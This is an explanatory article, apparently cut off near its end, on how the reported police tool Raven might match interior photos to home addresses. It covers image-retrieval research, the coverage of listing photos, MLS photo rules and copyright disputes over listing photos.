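# How the Raven police tool matches interior photos to specific homes

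## What Raven is reported to do

Raven is a tool that police in the United States use to identify the home shown in an indoor photo. The technology news site 404 Media reported in October 2026 that Raven compares a single interior photo, or just a fragment of one, with photos from property listings and names an exact address. 404 Media's example is a photo of a washing machine.

This account is based on a short summary of 404 Media's report, not the report itself. From the summary alone, it is unclear how Raven works internally or how often its addresses are correct. It is also unclear whether police get one address or a ranked list, whether the software can return no answer, and which crimes police use it for. Published research on similar systems explains how such a tool could work, but applying that research to Raven is an inference.

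Investigators were matching photos of rooms well before 2026. *Hotels-50K* (2019) introduced a collection of over a million hotel-room photos from 50,000 hotels. Human trafficking investigators, including staff at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, were already using its basic matching method. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) explained in *TraffickCam* that a photo of a victim in a hotel room ties that person directly to a place, which can help investigators verify where the trafficking happened and where the traffickers might operate next. Raven, as 404 Media reports it, applies the same idea to private homes.

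### Why investigators want to place a room

NCMEC collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online and makes them available to police. According to its *Every Image is a Crime Scene* (2024), most children in images of child sexual abuse know their abuser, who may be a parent, neighbor, babysitter or coach, and the abuse "typically occurs in a private home". The room in an image may therefore be in the abuser's home or the child's own, and its address could lead police to both people. It is unclear from the reported facts whether police use Raven in such cases.

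NCMEC began studying backgrounds in 2002, with two staff members and a US postal inspector. Shelley Allwang, who oversees the program today, says investigators had previously paid more attention to locating offenders than to identifying the children. Jen Newman, one of the two staff members, said they learned to study the backgrounds "like crime-scene photos". They listened for the call letters of a radio station playing in the room and looked through open windows for a statue or gazebo that somebody might recognize. Other useful clues included a Brownie uniform with a troop number on the sleeve, a store's shopping bag in an unusual color, and a striped receipt that a retailer could trace to a handful of its stores.

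This work takes time, and in September 2024 NCMEC had 30 analysts doing it. They reviewed as many as two million images and videos a week, looking for more than 37,700 unidentified children, 7,500 of whom had joined the list that year. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* puts the number of victims police have identified since the program began at more than 30,000. The two counts come from different dates, but the backlog is about as large as the number of victims identified over the program's two decades. NCMEC's *The work never stops* counts 21.3 million new reports in 2025, with more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Digital fingerprints of known files let staff set aside images of children whom police have already found, but a person still has to examine the room in an unfamiliar image.

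Many rooms have no uniform or shopping bag in them. Software that could match a plain room to an address would save much of this work when the address was right.

### Three ways to place a photo

An investigator who doesn't know where a photo was taken can check the file's metadata, reason from visible clues, or find another photo of the same place whose location is on record.

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture. Cameras and phones write it in a format called EXIF, which can include the date and GPS coordinates. When the coordinates are present, investigators need little else to locate the photo, and *Briefly*, from the website Global Child Exploitation Policy, lists finding such files quickly among the ways technology speeds up victim identification. But the coordinates are usually missing. *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking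 Investigation* (Bamigbade, Scanlon and Sheppard, 2024), a review of 123 articles, reports that messaging apps and social media typically strip location data when people share a photo. It describes locating a photo as straightforward with metadata and often difficult or impossible without it.

Facebook was already removing metadata from photos by spring 2019. Tests from that time, described in *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata* by IPTC, which maintains a standard for photo metadata, showed that Facebook kept only a few EXIF fields about rights in the image. More recently, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *GeoCloak* that major platforms and operating systems have begun to remove location data by default. Some platforms may still hold the coordinates. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that Facebook and Instagram keep the metadata they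 remove in a separate database. But a copy that has been shared several times online will probably contain no metadata.

Few images on the open web have usable coordinates. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited roughly 10 million images downloaded from a large public collection of web pictures, and about 102,000 of them had a GPS field. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found a precise latitude and longitude in 28.6%. If that share holds for the rest, about 29,000 images had exact coordinates, or 0.3% of the total. This low figure exaggerates the effect of stripping location data, because many web images are graphics that never had a location.

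When a photo has no metadata, investigators have to rely on clues in the picture itself, as NCMEC's analysts did with the troop number and the receipt. US Homeland Security has a laboratory for the same kind of work. A 2019 story in The Recorder describes its investigators going through images from a changing room at what looked like a YMCA until they noticed locker handles with unusual plastic hooks. A clue like this rules out most of the world, and then somebody has to find another to narrow the search further.

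AI models that accept images can now do a version of this in minutes, and the user needs no special training. Wu and colleagues give the example of a small floor sign in Khmer script, which a person could easily overlook but which is enough to place a scene in Cambodia. They tested several models on photos from four collections, excluding those that prominently showed world-famous landmarks. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the right city for 51.3% of the photos. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 48.3%, but it came within one kilometer of the true location for only 16.1%. A circle with a one-kilometer radius covers about three square kilometers, which in a built-up area can contain a thousand homes or more.

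Indoor photos are harder to locate than outdoor ones. A laundry room, for example, has no street signs, and the same washing machines are sold in every state. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 2,929 pictures that people had uploaded to Google Maps for restaurants, hotels, parks and other places across the United States, many of them interiors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at naming places, with the right city for 26.4% of the pictures and the right state for 49.5%. Its median error was 150 kilometers. On outdoor street scenes from around the world, the same model named the right city for 44.1% and had a median error of about four kilometers. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differ in other ways, and neither consists of private homes. Newer models do somewhat better.

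Sometimes a clue happens to contain an address, for example on a parcel label, but this has nothing to do with the room itself.

Software can avoid having to narrow down a location by finding another photo of the same place. This approach goes back to IM2GPS, a system that James Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008. According to *GeoToken* (2025), such software matches the photo against a large database of pictures with known coordinates, then predicts either the location of the best match or the average location of the several best. Averaging is reasonable for a beach or a mountain range, but it would be useless for homes because the midpoint between two candidate houses is a third house or the middle of a road. Software that names one address presumably has to choose one home and take the address from its listing.

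This is why only a matching photo leads directly from a room to an address. The software finds a photo already filed under an address and copies that address, so it doesn't have to deduce the region from the tiles or the window frame. The result is as precise as the record, even if the room contains few clues to its location.

Some evidence for the difference comes from *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026). *GeoSearch* takes existing systems that estimate a location using a fixed database and adds a web search for similar images, with a check on whether the image found shows the same scene. On a standard set of test photos, one of these systems, GeoRanker, placed 10.1% within one kilometer of the correct location without the search and 23.6% with it. Within 2,500 kilometers, roughly the right continent, the figures were 86.7% and 89.6%, so the search helped most, in relative terms,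 at the finest scale. These results call for some caution because the test photos come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The search may sometimes have found the same picture online, and the estimate also used text from the web pages. A private photo of someone's laundry room would not get that kind of help.

### The basic terms, with one laundry room

Suppose police have a photo of the upper half of a front-loading washing machine, a strip of green wall tile and the corner of a window. The photo, the addresses and the percentages in this example are invented.

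This is the **query image**, the photo whose location is unknown. The **gallery** is the set of photos with known locations that the software searches. Raven's gallery consists of photos from property listings, according to 404 Media. The software ranks the gallery photos by how closely they resemble the query image. Research systems often do this in two steps, with a quick numerical comparison followed by a slower check of the best candidates. The top result is a photo from a listing for 12 Alder Road, with green tile and a window in the same corner.

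That can be the right house only if the right house was in the gallery. **Coverage** is the share of homes with usable photos there. A home with no listing photos lowers coverage, and for this query, so does a home whose listing shows the kitchen and garden but not the laundry room. Le-Duc and colleagues point out that visual matching depends heavily on coverage and gets worse when the database has no similar locations. *GeoToken* makes the same point about regions with few photos.

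Coverage limits accuracy, however good the software is. If 60% of homes have a usable photo of the laundry room, and query images come from homes at random, then even flawless software can identify the right home for at most 60% of the images. Software that ranks the right home first in 80% of the cases where the gallery contains it would succeed for 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all query images. For the other 52%, software with no minimum match score would always give police a wrong address, because some home always ranks first. Software with a strict minimum would often give them no address, which is much less harmful.

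A result that names the wrong place is a **false match**. For example, a photo from 40 Alder Road, which has never been on the market, might match a listed house nearby because the builder used the same tile and window along the whole street. Hotels have a well-known version of this problem. Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues (2021) explain in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* that two rooms in one hotel may have little in common, while rooms in different hotels can look very similar, especially if the hotels belong to the same chain. Homes by the same developer, or apartments in one block, could plausibly cause the same confusion. The software may also rank the right house far down if its owners have retiled since the listing.

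At this point, 12 Alder Road is an **investigative lead**, meaning information that gives police a place to look but does not by itself prove a fact. They can compare the two pictures by eye, look for details that a neighboring house would not share, and find out who lived at the address at the relevant time. Checking who lived there matters even if the match is correct, because a match identifies the room but not when the query image was taken or who took it. If the listing is several years old, the current residents may have moved in long after the query image was taken.

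## How software finds another photo of the same room

In the Alder Road example, software ranked one laundry room above another. Computer scientists call this kind of ranking **image retrieval**. Most published systems convert every gallery photo into a list of numbers in advance. They then convert the query image in the same way and select the few gallery photos with the most similar lists. Finally, they compare those photos with the query image in more detail and look up the recorded location of the best match. Raven's design may differ.

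### Turning each photo into numbers

The list of numbers is called an **embedding**. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, computes it from the image so that similar images get similar lists. A typical embedding has several hundred to several thousand numbers, and usually no single number stands for anything as simple as "green tile".

*NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015) describes an influential way to compute embeddings for street scenes. A network computes descriptions of many small areas of the photo and assigns each description mainly to the closest of 64 types. For each type, it adds up the differences between the descriptions and a reference point. The rescaled totals form the embedding. The totals don't record where each area was in the photo, so the embedding changes little if the photographer steps to one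 side and a window moves across the frame. But a small distinctive detail, such as one cracked tile, also has little effect on the totals.

The software can compute the gallery's embeddings before anybody submits a query. When a query photo arrives, the network has to process only that photo, and the first search is arithmetic on stored numbers. Storage is manageable even for a very large gallery. Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) calculate in *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* that 100 million photos with 1,024 numbers each would need about 400 gigabytes of memory.

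### Ranking by cosine similarity

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, with each number giving the distance to travel in one direction. **Cosine similarity** is a score for how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 the highest. For a query embedding q and a gallery embedding g, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + qₙgₙ) / (length of q × length of g)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. *AirRoom* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to find other photos of the same room. Kamath and colleagues used it to list the five nearest matches for hotel-room photos.

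Suppose the embedding of the laundry room photo has only three numbers, (2, 2, 1), and the gallery has three rooms. The numbers in this example are invented. The listing photo from 7 Birch Lane has the embedding (7, 6, 6), the one from 12 Alder Road has (6, 3, 2), and the one from 3 Mill Street has (1, 4, 8).

For Birch Lane, the top of the formula is 2×7 + 2×6 + 1×6 = 32. The query embedding has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 and Birch Lane's has length √(49 + 36 + 36) = 11, so the similarity is 32 / 33, or 0.97. Alder Road gets 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95, and Mill Street gets 18 / (3 × 9) = 0.67. Birch Lane's numbers are much larger than the query's, but dividing by the lengths cancels out the difference in size, so only the proportions between the numbers affect the result.

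The software ranks the Birch Lane photo first, but it shows the wrong house. The photo was taken from almost the same angle as the query image and shows a laundry room with a white machine against a green painted wall. The Alder Road listing photo shows the right room, but it also includes a sink and a door that are outside the query image, which makes its embedding less similar to the query's. If the software stopped here, it would give police the Birch Lane address.

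### Comparing the best candidates in detail

Researchers call the slower check of the best candidates **re-ranking**. It often uses **local features**, which are descriptions of small parts of an image, such as the corner of a tile or the edge of a dial. For each local feature in the query image, the software finds the most similar one in the candidate photo. Many of these pairs will be wrong because different tile corners look similar.

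A geometric check removes many of the wrong pairs. If the two photos show the same room from different positions, the window, the tap and the dial should all shift across the picture in a related way. A pair that links the dial to a doorknob won't fit. The usual method, RANSAC, picks a few pairs at random, works out what change of view would carry those details from one photo to the other, and counts how many other pairs fit that change. After many tries, it keeps the change that fits the most pairs, as *Recent Advance in Content-based Image Retrieval* (2017) explains. Researchers call the pairs that fit "inliers", and most re-ranking methods score a candidate photo by its number of inliers, according to *Are Local Features All You Need for Cross-Domain Visual Place Recognition?* (2023).

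In the example, the Alder Road photo has 41 consistent matches with the query image, including the grout lines and the window latch. Birch Lane has nine, because a painted wall has no grout lines and its machine is a different model. Re-ranking therefore reverses the order of the first two:

| Gallery photo | Embedding | Cosine similarity | First rank | Consistent matches | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
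| 7 Birch Lane | (7, 6, 6) | 0.97 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 Alder Road | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 | 2 | 41 | 1 |
| 3 Mill Street | (1, 4, 8) | 0.67 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The result would be less clear if Birch Lane had the same model of washing machine. The dial, drawer and door are in the same places on every machine of that model, so those matches would pass the geometric check in the wrong house too.

Rooms cause other problems for this method. Taira, Okutomi and colleagues studied these problems in two university buildings for *InLoc* (2018). They searched nearly 10,000 images for the places shown in 329 phone photos they took months later. The system chose 100 candidates by embedding, re-ranked them by consistent matches and kept ten. Ordinary local features come from points that stand out, and a bare wall has few of them. The features the software did find were often bunched together on lettering or patterned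 sofa fabric. Describing the whole picture on a regular grid instead, including the walls, improved the share of photos located correctly by about 15%.

Even then, unrelated rooms could have many consistent matches if they were bare or full of repeated elements. To address this, Taira and colleagues used 3D scans of the buildings to generate the view a camera would have from the estimated position. The system compared that view with the query image and counted differences against a candidate as well as similarities in its favor. The complete system placed 69.9% of the photos within a meter of the right position, compared with 42.6% for an embedding search followed by ordinary local features. An ordinary listing photo doesn't come with a 3D scan, but a person comparing the two pictures can also look for things that don't match.

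AirRoom is closer to what a tool for homes would need because it identifies the room rather than the camera's exact position. It picks five candidate photos by comparing whole-image embeddings, then narrows them to two by comparing objects. It also compares a larger patch around each object that includes neighboring objects, since a desk could be in a dining hall or an office, but a desk with a keyboard is probably in an office. Finally, it chooses whichever of the two photos has more points that match the query photo.

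On a test set of 105 rooms, a general-purpose whole-image embedding alone identified the right room for 53.9% of the query images. Adding all of AirRoom's steps raised this to 71.0%, or to 66.1% without the final count of matching points. A better whole-image method, AnyLoc, scored 89.7% with none of the extra steps, and AirRoom's best version scored 93.8%, so the choice of embedding mattered more than all the steps after it. The test was also fairly easy, because the gallery had only 105 photos, one for each room, and, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had moved the furniture between photos.

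With the best current embeddings, re-ranking can make results worse. In *To Match or Not to Match*, Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues (2025) added 18 matching methods to a strong embedding search and measured **top-k accuracy**, the share of queries whose correct answer is among the first k results. In their only indoor test, on photos from a shopping mall, 15 of the 18 methods raised top-1 accuracy, the best of them from 87.7% to 94.8%. On street photos of Pittsburgh, all 18 lowered top-1 accuracy, and even the best of them reduced it from 94.1% to 88.8%. In one failure, the right photo had seven consistent matches with the query image and a wrong photo had 26.

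The mall result suggests that re-ranking is still worthwhile indoors, but Sferrazza and colleagues counted any result within 25 meters of the true location as correct. For homes, that could include the house next door or the apartment upstairs.

They recommend first using the number of consistent matches to judge how far to trust the top result, and re-ranking only when that number is low. A police tool could use the same number to decide when to return no address.

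Re-ranking also can't recover a photo that the first search missed. *A Benchmark on Tricks for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2019) notes that geometric checks take too much computation to run on every photo in a large gallery, so they help only if the right photo is already among the candidates. In a hard test by Sferrazza and colleagues, which matched night photos of San Francisco against a gallery of 2.8 million images, none of the 100 candidates was correct for 15% of the queries.

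### The address comes from the listing

Once the software has chosen the Alder Road photo as the best match, it looks up the address, 12 Alder Road, in the record attached to that photo. The embedding and the matching grout lines don't contain the address. *InLoc* describes the general method as "transferring the geotag" (the stored location) of the most similar image.

An error in the record therefore causes an error in the result. If an agent has used a photo of one apartment to advertise another in the same building, the software can match the photo correctly and still name the wrong apartment.

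Some records have no exact location. Liu, Arnedillo-Sánchez and Chen (2022), in *Identification of the Breach of Short-term Rental Regulations*, compared indoor photos from Airbnb posts in Ireland to find posts that showed the same home. Airbnb had replaced each home's coordinates with a random point up to 150 meters away, so matching a room to one of these posts would narrow the search to a circle of about seven hectares but wouldn't give an address. Liu and colleagues had to remove outdoor pictures before comparing posts, because two different houses could have the same landscape photo. Without exact locations, they couldn't check how often their matches were right.

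### How training brings photos of one room together

A good embedding has to ignore a change of camera angle but respond to a change of room. Networks learn this from examples, and one common method is the **triplet loss**. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from what its developers want, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used the triplet loss for face recognition, but the same calculation works for rooms. Each triplet has an anchor photo, a positive photo of the same room and a negative photo of a different room:

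loss = the larger of 0 and (D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + margin)

D is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero only when the squared distance from the anchor to the negative exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the positive by at least the margin. Schroff and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 and scaled every embedding to length 1. At that length, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so the nearest photos have the highest cosine similarity.

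The laundry room photos can form a triplet, with the query image as the anchor, Alder Road as the positive and Birch Lane as the negative. The squared distance from the query is about 0.10 to Alder Road and 0.06 to Birch Lane. The loss is 0.10 − 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.24, so training would adjust the network to bring the two Alder Road photos closer together and move Birch Lane away. If Mill Street is the negative instead, its squared distance is 0.67. Since 0.10 − 0.67 + 0.2 is below zero, the loss is 0. That triplet would not change the network, because the network already separates the two rooms.

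Most randomly chosen triplets are as easy as the Mill Street one, so developers look for harder ones. But using the hardest triplets early in training can lead the network to give every image the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing negatives that were farther from the query image than the positive was, but still within the margin. By that rule, Birch Lane would be too hard to start with, since it is closer to the query image than Alder Road is.

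The choice of positives also matters. Arandjelović and colleagues trained their network on Google Street View pictures of the same places from different years. GPS showed which pictures were taken near each other, but nearby cameras may have faced opposite ways, so the method used the most similar-looking nearby picture as the positive for each anchor. In one test, this training raised the top-1 accuracy of a simpler version of the network from 33.5% to 68.5%. When all the training pictures of a place came from the same time, accuracy reached only 38.7%. The same parked cars appeared in every picture of a place, so the network had learned to recognize cars.

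Training on property photos could go wrong in a similar way. The photos in one listing probably come from a single visit, so they show the same towels and the same light. A network trained only on these might rely on the towels, which would help little with a photo from another year. Photos from two different sales of the same home would make better training pairs.

The triplet loss is no longer the only good option. Berton and colleagues tried 34 losses and kept the 12 that performed best, including a version of the triplet loss. One family, including the triplet loss, compares embeddings directly. The other trains the network to sort images into known classes. Direct comparison did better when the computer could process more than about 256 to 512 images at a time, and sorting did better with fewer. Both still worked well with a few wrong labels, and adding more data helped more than labeling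 it carefully. In a tool that matches homes, a wrong address in the training data would probably do little harm, but the same error in the gallery could send police to the wrong home.

### Searching for details first

The software usually compares whole photos first, then examines details only in the most similar ones. This can miss a match when the query image shows only part of a room. Suppose police have a close-up of the washing machine, which takes up one corner of the Alder Road listing photo. Most of the listing photo's embedding describes the sink, door and floor, so its cosine similarity to the close-up may be low. If the listing photo ranks 4,000th and the software re-ranks only the first 100, it never compares the details that would have matched.

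Searching by local features from the start avoids this. *Yes, we CANN* (Aiger, Araujo and Lynen, 2023) introduces a fast way to do it. For each detail in the query image, the method finds the most similar detail in each gallery photo and scores that photo by how alike the two details are. A photo's total is the sum of these scores. The sink and the door at Alder Road don't lower the total, because only details in the query image count toward it.

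CANN sorts the gallery's details in advance into cells of similar descriptions, because comparing every pair of details would take far too long in a large gallery. Each cell stores only a list of the photos that have a detail in it. A search looks up the cells for the query's details and collects the photos listed there. In tests that included a shopping mall and a subway station, this method found the right places more reliably than whole-image embeddings.

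*Global-to-Local or Local-to-Global?* (Aiger, Cao and colleagues, September 2025) presents a complete system that reverses the usual order. It searches by local features first, using CANN, and then re-ranks the results with temporary embeddings created for each query. To create them, the system takes the top 700 candidates, measures how well their details match one another and the query image, and positions photos with similar details close together. It then combines these positions with ordinary whole-image embeddings to reorder the list.

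The tests used 70 query images of landmarks in Oxford and 70 in Paris. Each system received a **mean average precision (mAP)** score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the correct images rank nearer the top. With a million unrelated photos added to the gallery, the new system scored 79.8 on the harder Oxford test and 83.4 on the harder Paris test. AMES, the best system that searched whole images first, scored 77.7 and 82.0. The new system scored higher in six of eight comparisons, and AMES scored higher in the two Oxford tests without the extra photos.

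These results support searching for details first, but less strongly than it appears from the scores. On the Paris set, both kinds of first search found about the same number of correct images among the top 1,600, so the improvement came mainly from the re-ranking. The re-ranking uses similarities among the candidates, so it suits famous buildings with many photos in the gallery. A laundry room may have only one listing photo, so the benefit for homes could be smaller.

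Local features also take up more space. The system stores about 21 kilobytes per photo, compared with about four for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. For 100 million photos, the total would be roughly two terabytes instead of 400 gigabytes. Speed is less of an obstacle, since a search of the million-photo gallery took about 0.7 seconds on a 24-core processor.

A compromise that takes less computation is to give each gallery photo several embeddings. In *Patch-wise Retrieval*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) divide each photo into grids of four and nine pieces and compute an embedding for each piece and for the whole photo. The software compares the query image with all 14 embeddings and keeps the highest score. One piece of the Alder Road photo might contain little except the washing machine, and so match the close-up much better than the whole photo does. On a collection of photos of particular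 objects, this kind of search raised mAP from 40.6 to 57.5 with the same network. It also identifies the piece that produced the match, so an investigator could check whether the software had matched the machine or just a similar stretch of wall.

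## What property listings supply, and what they miss

Property listings are a good source of gallery photos because one listing often shows several rooms and gives one address for all of them. If the listing for 12 Alder Road includes the kitchen, bathroom and laundry room, a photo of any of the three could lead police to the house.

Many US listings begin in a multiple listing service (MLS), a database where a region's real estate agents share details of homes for sale. Property websites receive copies of these listings. In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.*, a federal appeals court decision, Judge McKeown (2019) explained that Zillow, one of the largest of these websites, gets its photos in digital feeds from agents, brokerages and MLSs. Zillow claims to include "most homes in America", on and off the market, but its page about a home doesn't necessarily have photos of the rooms.

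Redfin, a brokerage with its own property website, displays floor plans and 3D tours as well as photos, according to its *MLS Listing Photos*. A 3D tour can show corners that the photographer left out, and it might allow the kind of check that Taira and colleagues made with their building scans. It is unclear whether Raven uses floor plans or 3D tours.

### Photos that stay after a sale

An MLS usually keeps its photos after a home sells. Connecticut's SmartMLS makes them part of a permanent record, and even its own staff can't delete them, according to SmartMLS's *Deleting photos or supplements from a permanently off market listing*. An agent who removes photos just before the sale closes faces a $250 fine, and the photos go back up. SmartMLS's *Why can't we remove photos from a permanently off market listing?* explains that the MLS keeps old photos because agents use them to compare similar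 properties and because they show what owners have since improved.

The public now sees much less of this record in some states. Since March 2021, New York's OneKey MLS has allowed public websites to show only the primary photo of a sold home, according to the Long Island Board of Realtors' *OneKey MLS rule 712 regarding photos on IDX and deletion of photos*. SmartMLS adopted a similar rule that June. California's CRMLS did so in February 2026 and also applied it to past listings. CRMLS's *Safety First* cites fears that burglars would study the rooms and that scammers would reuse the photos in fake listings. The primary photo normally shows the front of the house, so these rules leave public websites with almost nothing that a tool for matching interiors could use.

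The rules have gaps. They apply to IDX, the system that brokers' websites use to display one another's listings. Realtor.com isn't an IDX site, so the SmartMLS rule doesn't cover it. Full sets of photos also remain inside the MLS. CRMLS's *How to update listing internet settings and photo syndication feed settings* warns that CRMLS can't guarantee other websites will delete photos they already have.

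The contents of a gallery therefore depend on when and where its makers got the photos. A gallery made from public pages in 2025 could include thousands of Californian kitchens that one made today would miss, and a gallery made from inside an MLS could include them all. It is unclear which kind Raven searches.

### How many homes a gallery could cover

There appears to be no official count of US homes with interior photos in a listing, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Americans bought 4.06 million previously occupied homes in 2025, according to National Association of Realtors figures in PBS's *2025 home sales stuck at 30-year low* (2026). The country had 148.7 million housing units at the end of that year, according to Census Bureau data quoted by the website Permille. One year of sales therefore covers at most 2.7% of all homes, or 3.0% of the 133.7 million occupied homes that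 NAHB (2026), the home builders' association, reports.

A gallery can build up over many years. The Independent (2026) gives 5.2 million sales as the more usual annual pace, which is 3.5% of today's homes. Ten years at that pace would produce 52 million sales, or 35% of homes, but some homes would sell more than once. If every home were equally likely to sell each year, the share sold at least once would be 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%, after 10 years and about 51% after 20. The true shares are probably lower, because some homes sell repeatedly while others stay with one family for decades.

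Sales figures leave out homes that were listed but didn't sell. *What do online listings tell us about the housing market?* (Loberto, Luciani and Pangallo, 2020) cites earlier research finding that about half of US listings end in withdrawal. Doubling the annual sales rate to include these listings gives an estimate that about 52% of homes are listed at least once in ten years, and 77% in 20. These figures overstate photo coverage, because many owners who withdraw a home list it again later, and old listings may have few photos or none.

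Rentals could raise coverage further. Tenants live in about 45.9 million US homes, or 31% of the total, and landlords may advertise a rental several times between sales. Redfin receives rental photos from MLSs, other websites and landlords who use its tools. No figure is available for how many rental ads show the actual home, so it is hard to say how much rental photos would add.

Coverage also varies by place. In the first nine months of 2025, homes sold most often in Virginia Beach and West Palm Beach and least often in New York and Los Angeles, according to Redfin's *Only 28 Out of Every 1,000 U.S. Homes Changed Hands This Year* (2025). A gallery of sale listings would probably miss more homes in the two largest US cities than in a Florida suburb.

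### More ads than homes

A gallery can cover fewer homes than its size suggests. Loberto and colleagues studied 1.4 million sale ads for homes in 109 Italian cities, posted on the country's largest property website between 2015 and 2018. Many homes appeared more than once, because the owner had hired several agents or because one agent had posted a new ad to attract attention. Merging the duplicates left about 950,000 homes, or 67% of the number of ads. In Rome, each listed home had 1.8 ads on average.

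To find the duplicates, the researchers first compared photos by eye in about 18,000 pairs of ads and decided whether each pair showed the same home. They used these decisions to train a program that compared the ads' written descriptions and recorded features, such as location and condition. Because the program didn't use photos, its results don't show how well software can match rooms. The comparisons by eye suggest that people can often recognize a home from two sets of listing photos, though the researchers had no independent record of which pairs showed the same home.

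The merged totals were much closer to official figures. In 2018 about 322,000 ads left the website, but only 197,506 homes were sold in those cities. After merging, 189,505 homes left the website. That is 8,001 fewer than were sold, so at least 4% of the homes sold that year were probably never on the country's most popular property website. The real share must be higher, since some of the homes that left the website hadn't sold.

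The 67% figure may not hold in the United States, because duplicates are more common where several agents advertise the same home. But Zillow also receives multiple copies of the same photo from different feeds, according to McKeown, and each new sale of a home adds another listing. A gallery with a hundred million photos could cover far fewer homes than you might expect from its size.

Duplicate ads can help when they show a room from a new angle or in a different year, but they can also introduce errors. Italian sellers could type an address or mark a spot on a map, so two ads for one apartment sometimes had slightly different locations. In a dense city, that difference could send police to the building next door.

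### Missing rooms and old photos

A listing doesn't have to show every room. CRMLS lets agents remove photos at a client's request before a buyer signs a contract, as long as at least one remaining photo shows a substantial part of the exterior. Even a listing with 30 photos may not show the laundry room, because agents choose photos that will help sell the home. It is unclear how often they include a photo of the laundry room.

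The photos may also be decades old. At the 2025 rate of sales, the average home would sell only once every 37 years, and its owners may replace the tile in that time.

Furniture changes more often than tile. Sellers usually take their furniture with them, so a photo taken after the sale will probably show the same windows and doors as the listing but different beds and sofas. A photo taken shortly before the sale would be easier to match. AirRoom's high scores came from rooms where nobody had moved the furniture, so they are a poor guide to how well matching works after a sale.

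Some furniture in listing photos never belonged to the residents. Agents may bring in furniture for the photos (staging) or add it with software (virtual staging). CRMLS's *Get Ready for 2026* lists virtual staging among the most common digital changes, along with adding or removing appliances. Matching software could therefore match a washing machine that was never in the house, or miss one that an editor had erased.

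California now requires agents to disclose such changes in sale ads and link to the unaltered picture, according to an analysis of *AB 2025*, a 2026 California Assembly bill. A gallery could use the unaltered picture instead, if its makers collected it. The requirement doesn't cover cropping, straightening, sharpening or color correction unless the edit changes how the property is represented. Those edits should cause less trouble for matching, although color correction could make green tile look gray.

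Suppose that half of all homes have been listed, 60% of those listings show the laundry room, and 80% of those laundry rooms still look much the same. With these invented percentages, listings would provide a usable photo of the laundry room for 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of homes. Low coverage also makes any address the software returns less reliable.

### Matching rental photos without addresses

In the Irish study, Liu and colleagues wanted to find owners renting out more than one home in areas with strict rental rules. An owner with two listings might have two homes, but might also have listed one home twice or advertised two bedrooms in the same house. Airbnb had blurred each home's location, so the researchers compared the indoor photos to tell these cases apart.

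Their software treated two posts as the same home if at least two photos from one were more than 95% similar to photos from the other, or if one pair was 100% similar. Posts for different bedrooms in the same house could pass this test because they often showed the same kitchen, hallway or bathroom.

Requiring two similar photos gives some protection against coincidental matches. In the earlier example, the wrong laundry room at Birch Lane had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the query image, so a single-photo rule with a 95% threshold would have accepted it. Police with only one photo can't require a second match. Under the Irish rule, they would need a similarity of 100%, which would usually mean finding a copy of the same picture.

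Liu and colleagues flagged 845 of 1,713 rentals as possible breaches but, as with the photo matches, couldn't check how many were correct. Because the locations were blurred, they counted any rental within 150 meters of a permit as having one, even if several homes were that close. They advise readers to be skeptical of the flags.

People could have compared a sample of the photos, as they did for the Italian team, but the study reports no such test. It therefore describes a possible matching rule without showing that 95% is a good threshold. The task was also much easier than a national search, because the software only had to compare posts by the same owner.

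### Who owns the photos

The person who lives in a home usually doesn't own its listing photos. In the case that McKeown's opinion decided, the copyright belonged to VHT, the country's largest professional real estate photography studio, which licensed its photographers' pictures to agents and brokers to market each property. Redfin says its listing photos belong to the agent or photographer. An agent quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Off the Market Doesn't Always Mean Off the Internet* says they become the property of the MLS. But VHT kept its copyright, so that can't be true of every listing, and ownership depends on the contracts.

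VHT sued Zillow in 2015, partly because 54,257 of its photos had stayed on the website after the homes sold. Zillow's suppliers gave it either "evergreen" rights, which had no time limit, or "deciduous" rights, which ended when the listing did. If the same photo arrived with both kinds, Zillow's software gave priority to the evergreen copy. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2019 that Zillow hadn't directly infringed VHT's copyright in these photos. The suppliers had chosen the photos and certified the rights, and Zillow had designed its system to follow those rights.

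Zillow lost on a smaller group of photos. Its home design section, Digs, let people search for rooms by features such as style, cost and color. Zillow's staff had selected and tagged 3,921 VHT photos for this search. Zillow argued that Digs was a search engine and that its copying was **fair use**, a defense that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

Courts consider four things when deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it gives the work a new purpose. The court had accepted small, low-quality copies of photos in Google's image search because they directed people to the websites where the photos came from. Another appeals court had accepted Google Books, which let people search millions of books but showed them only short extracts.

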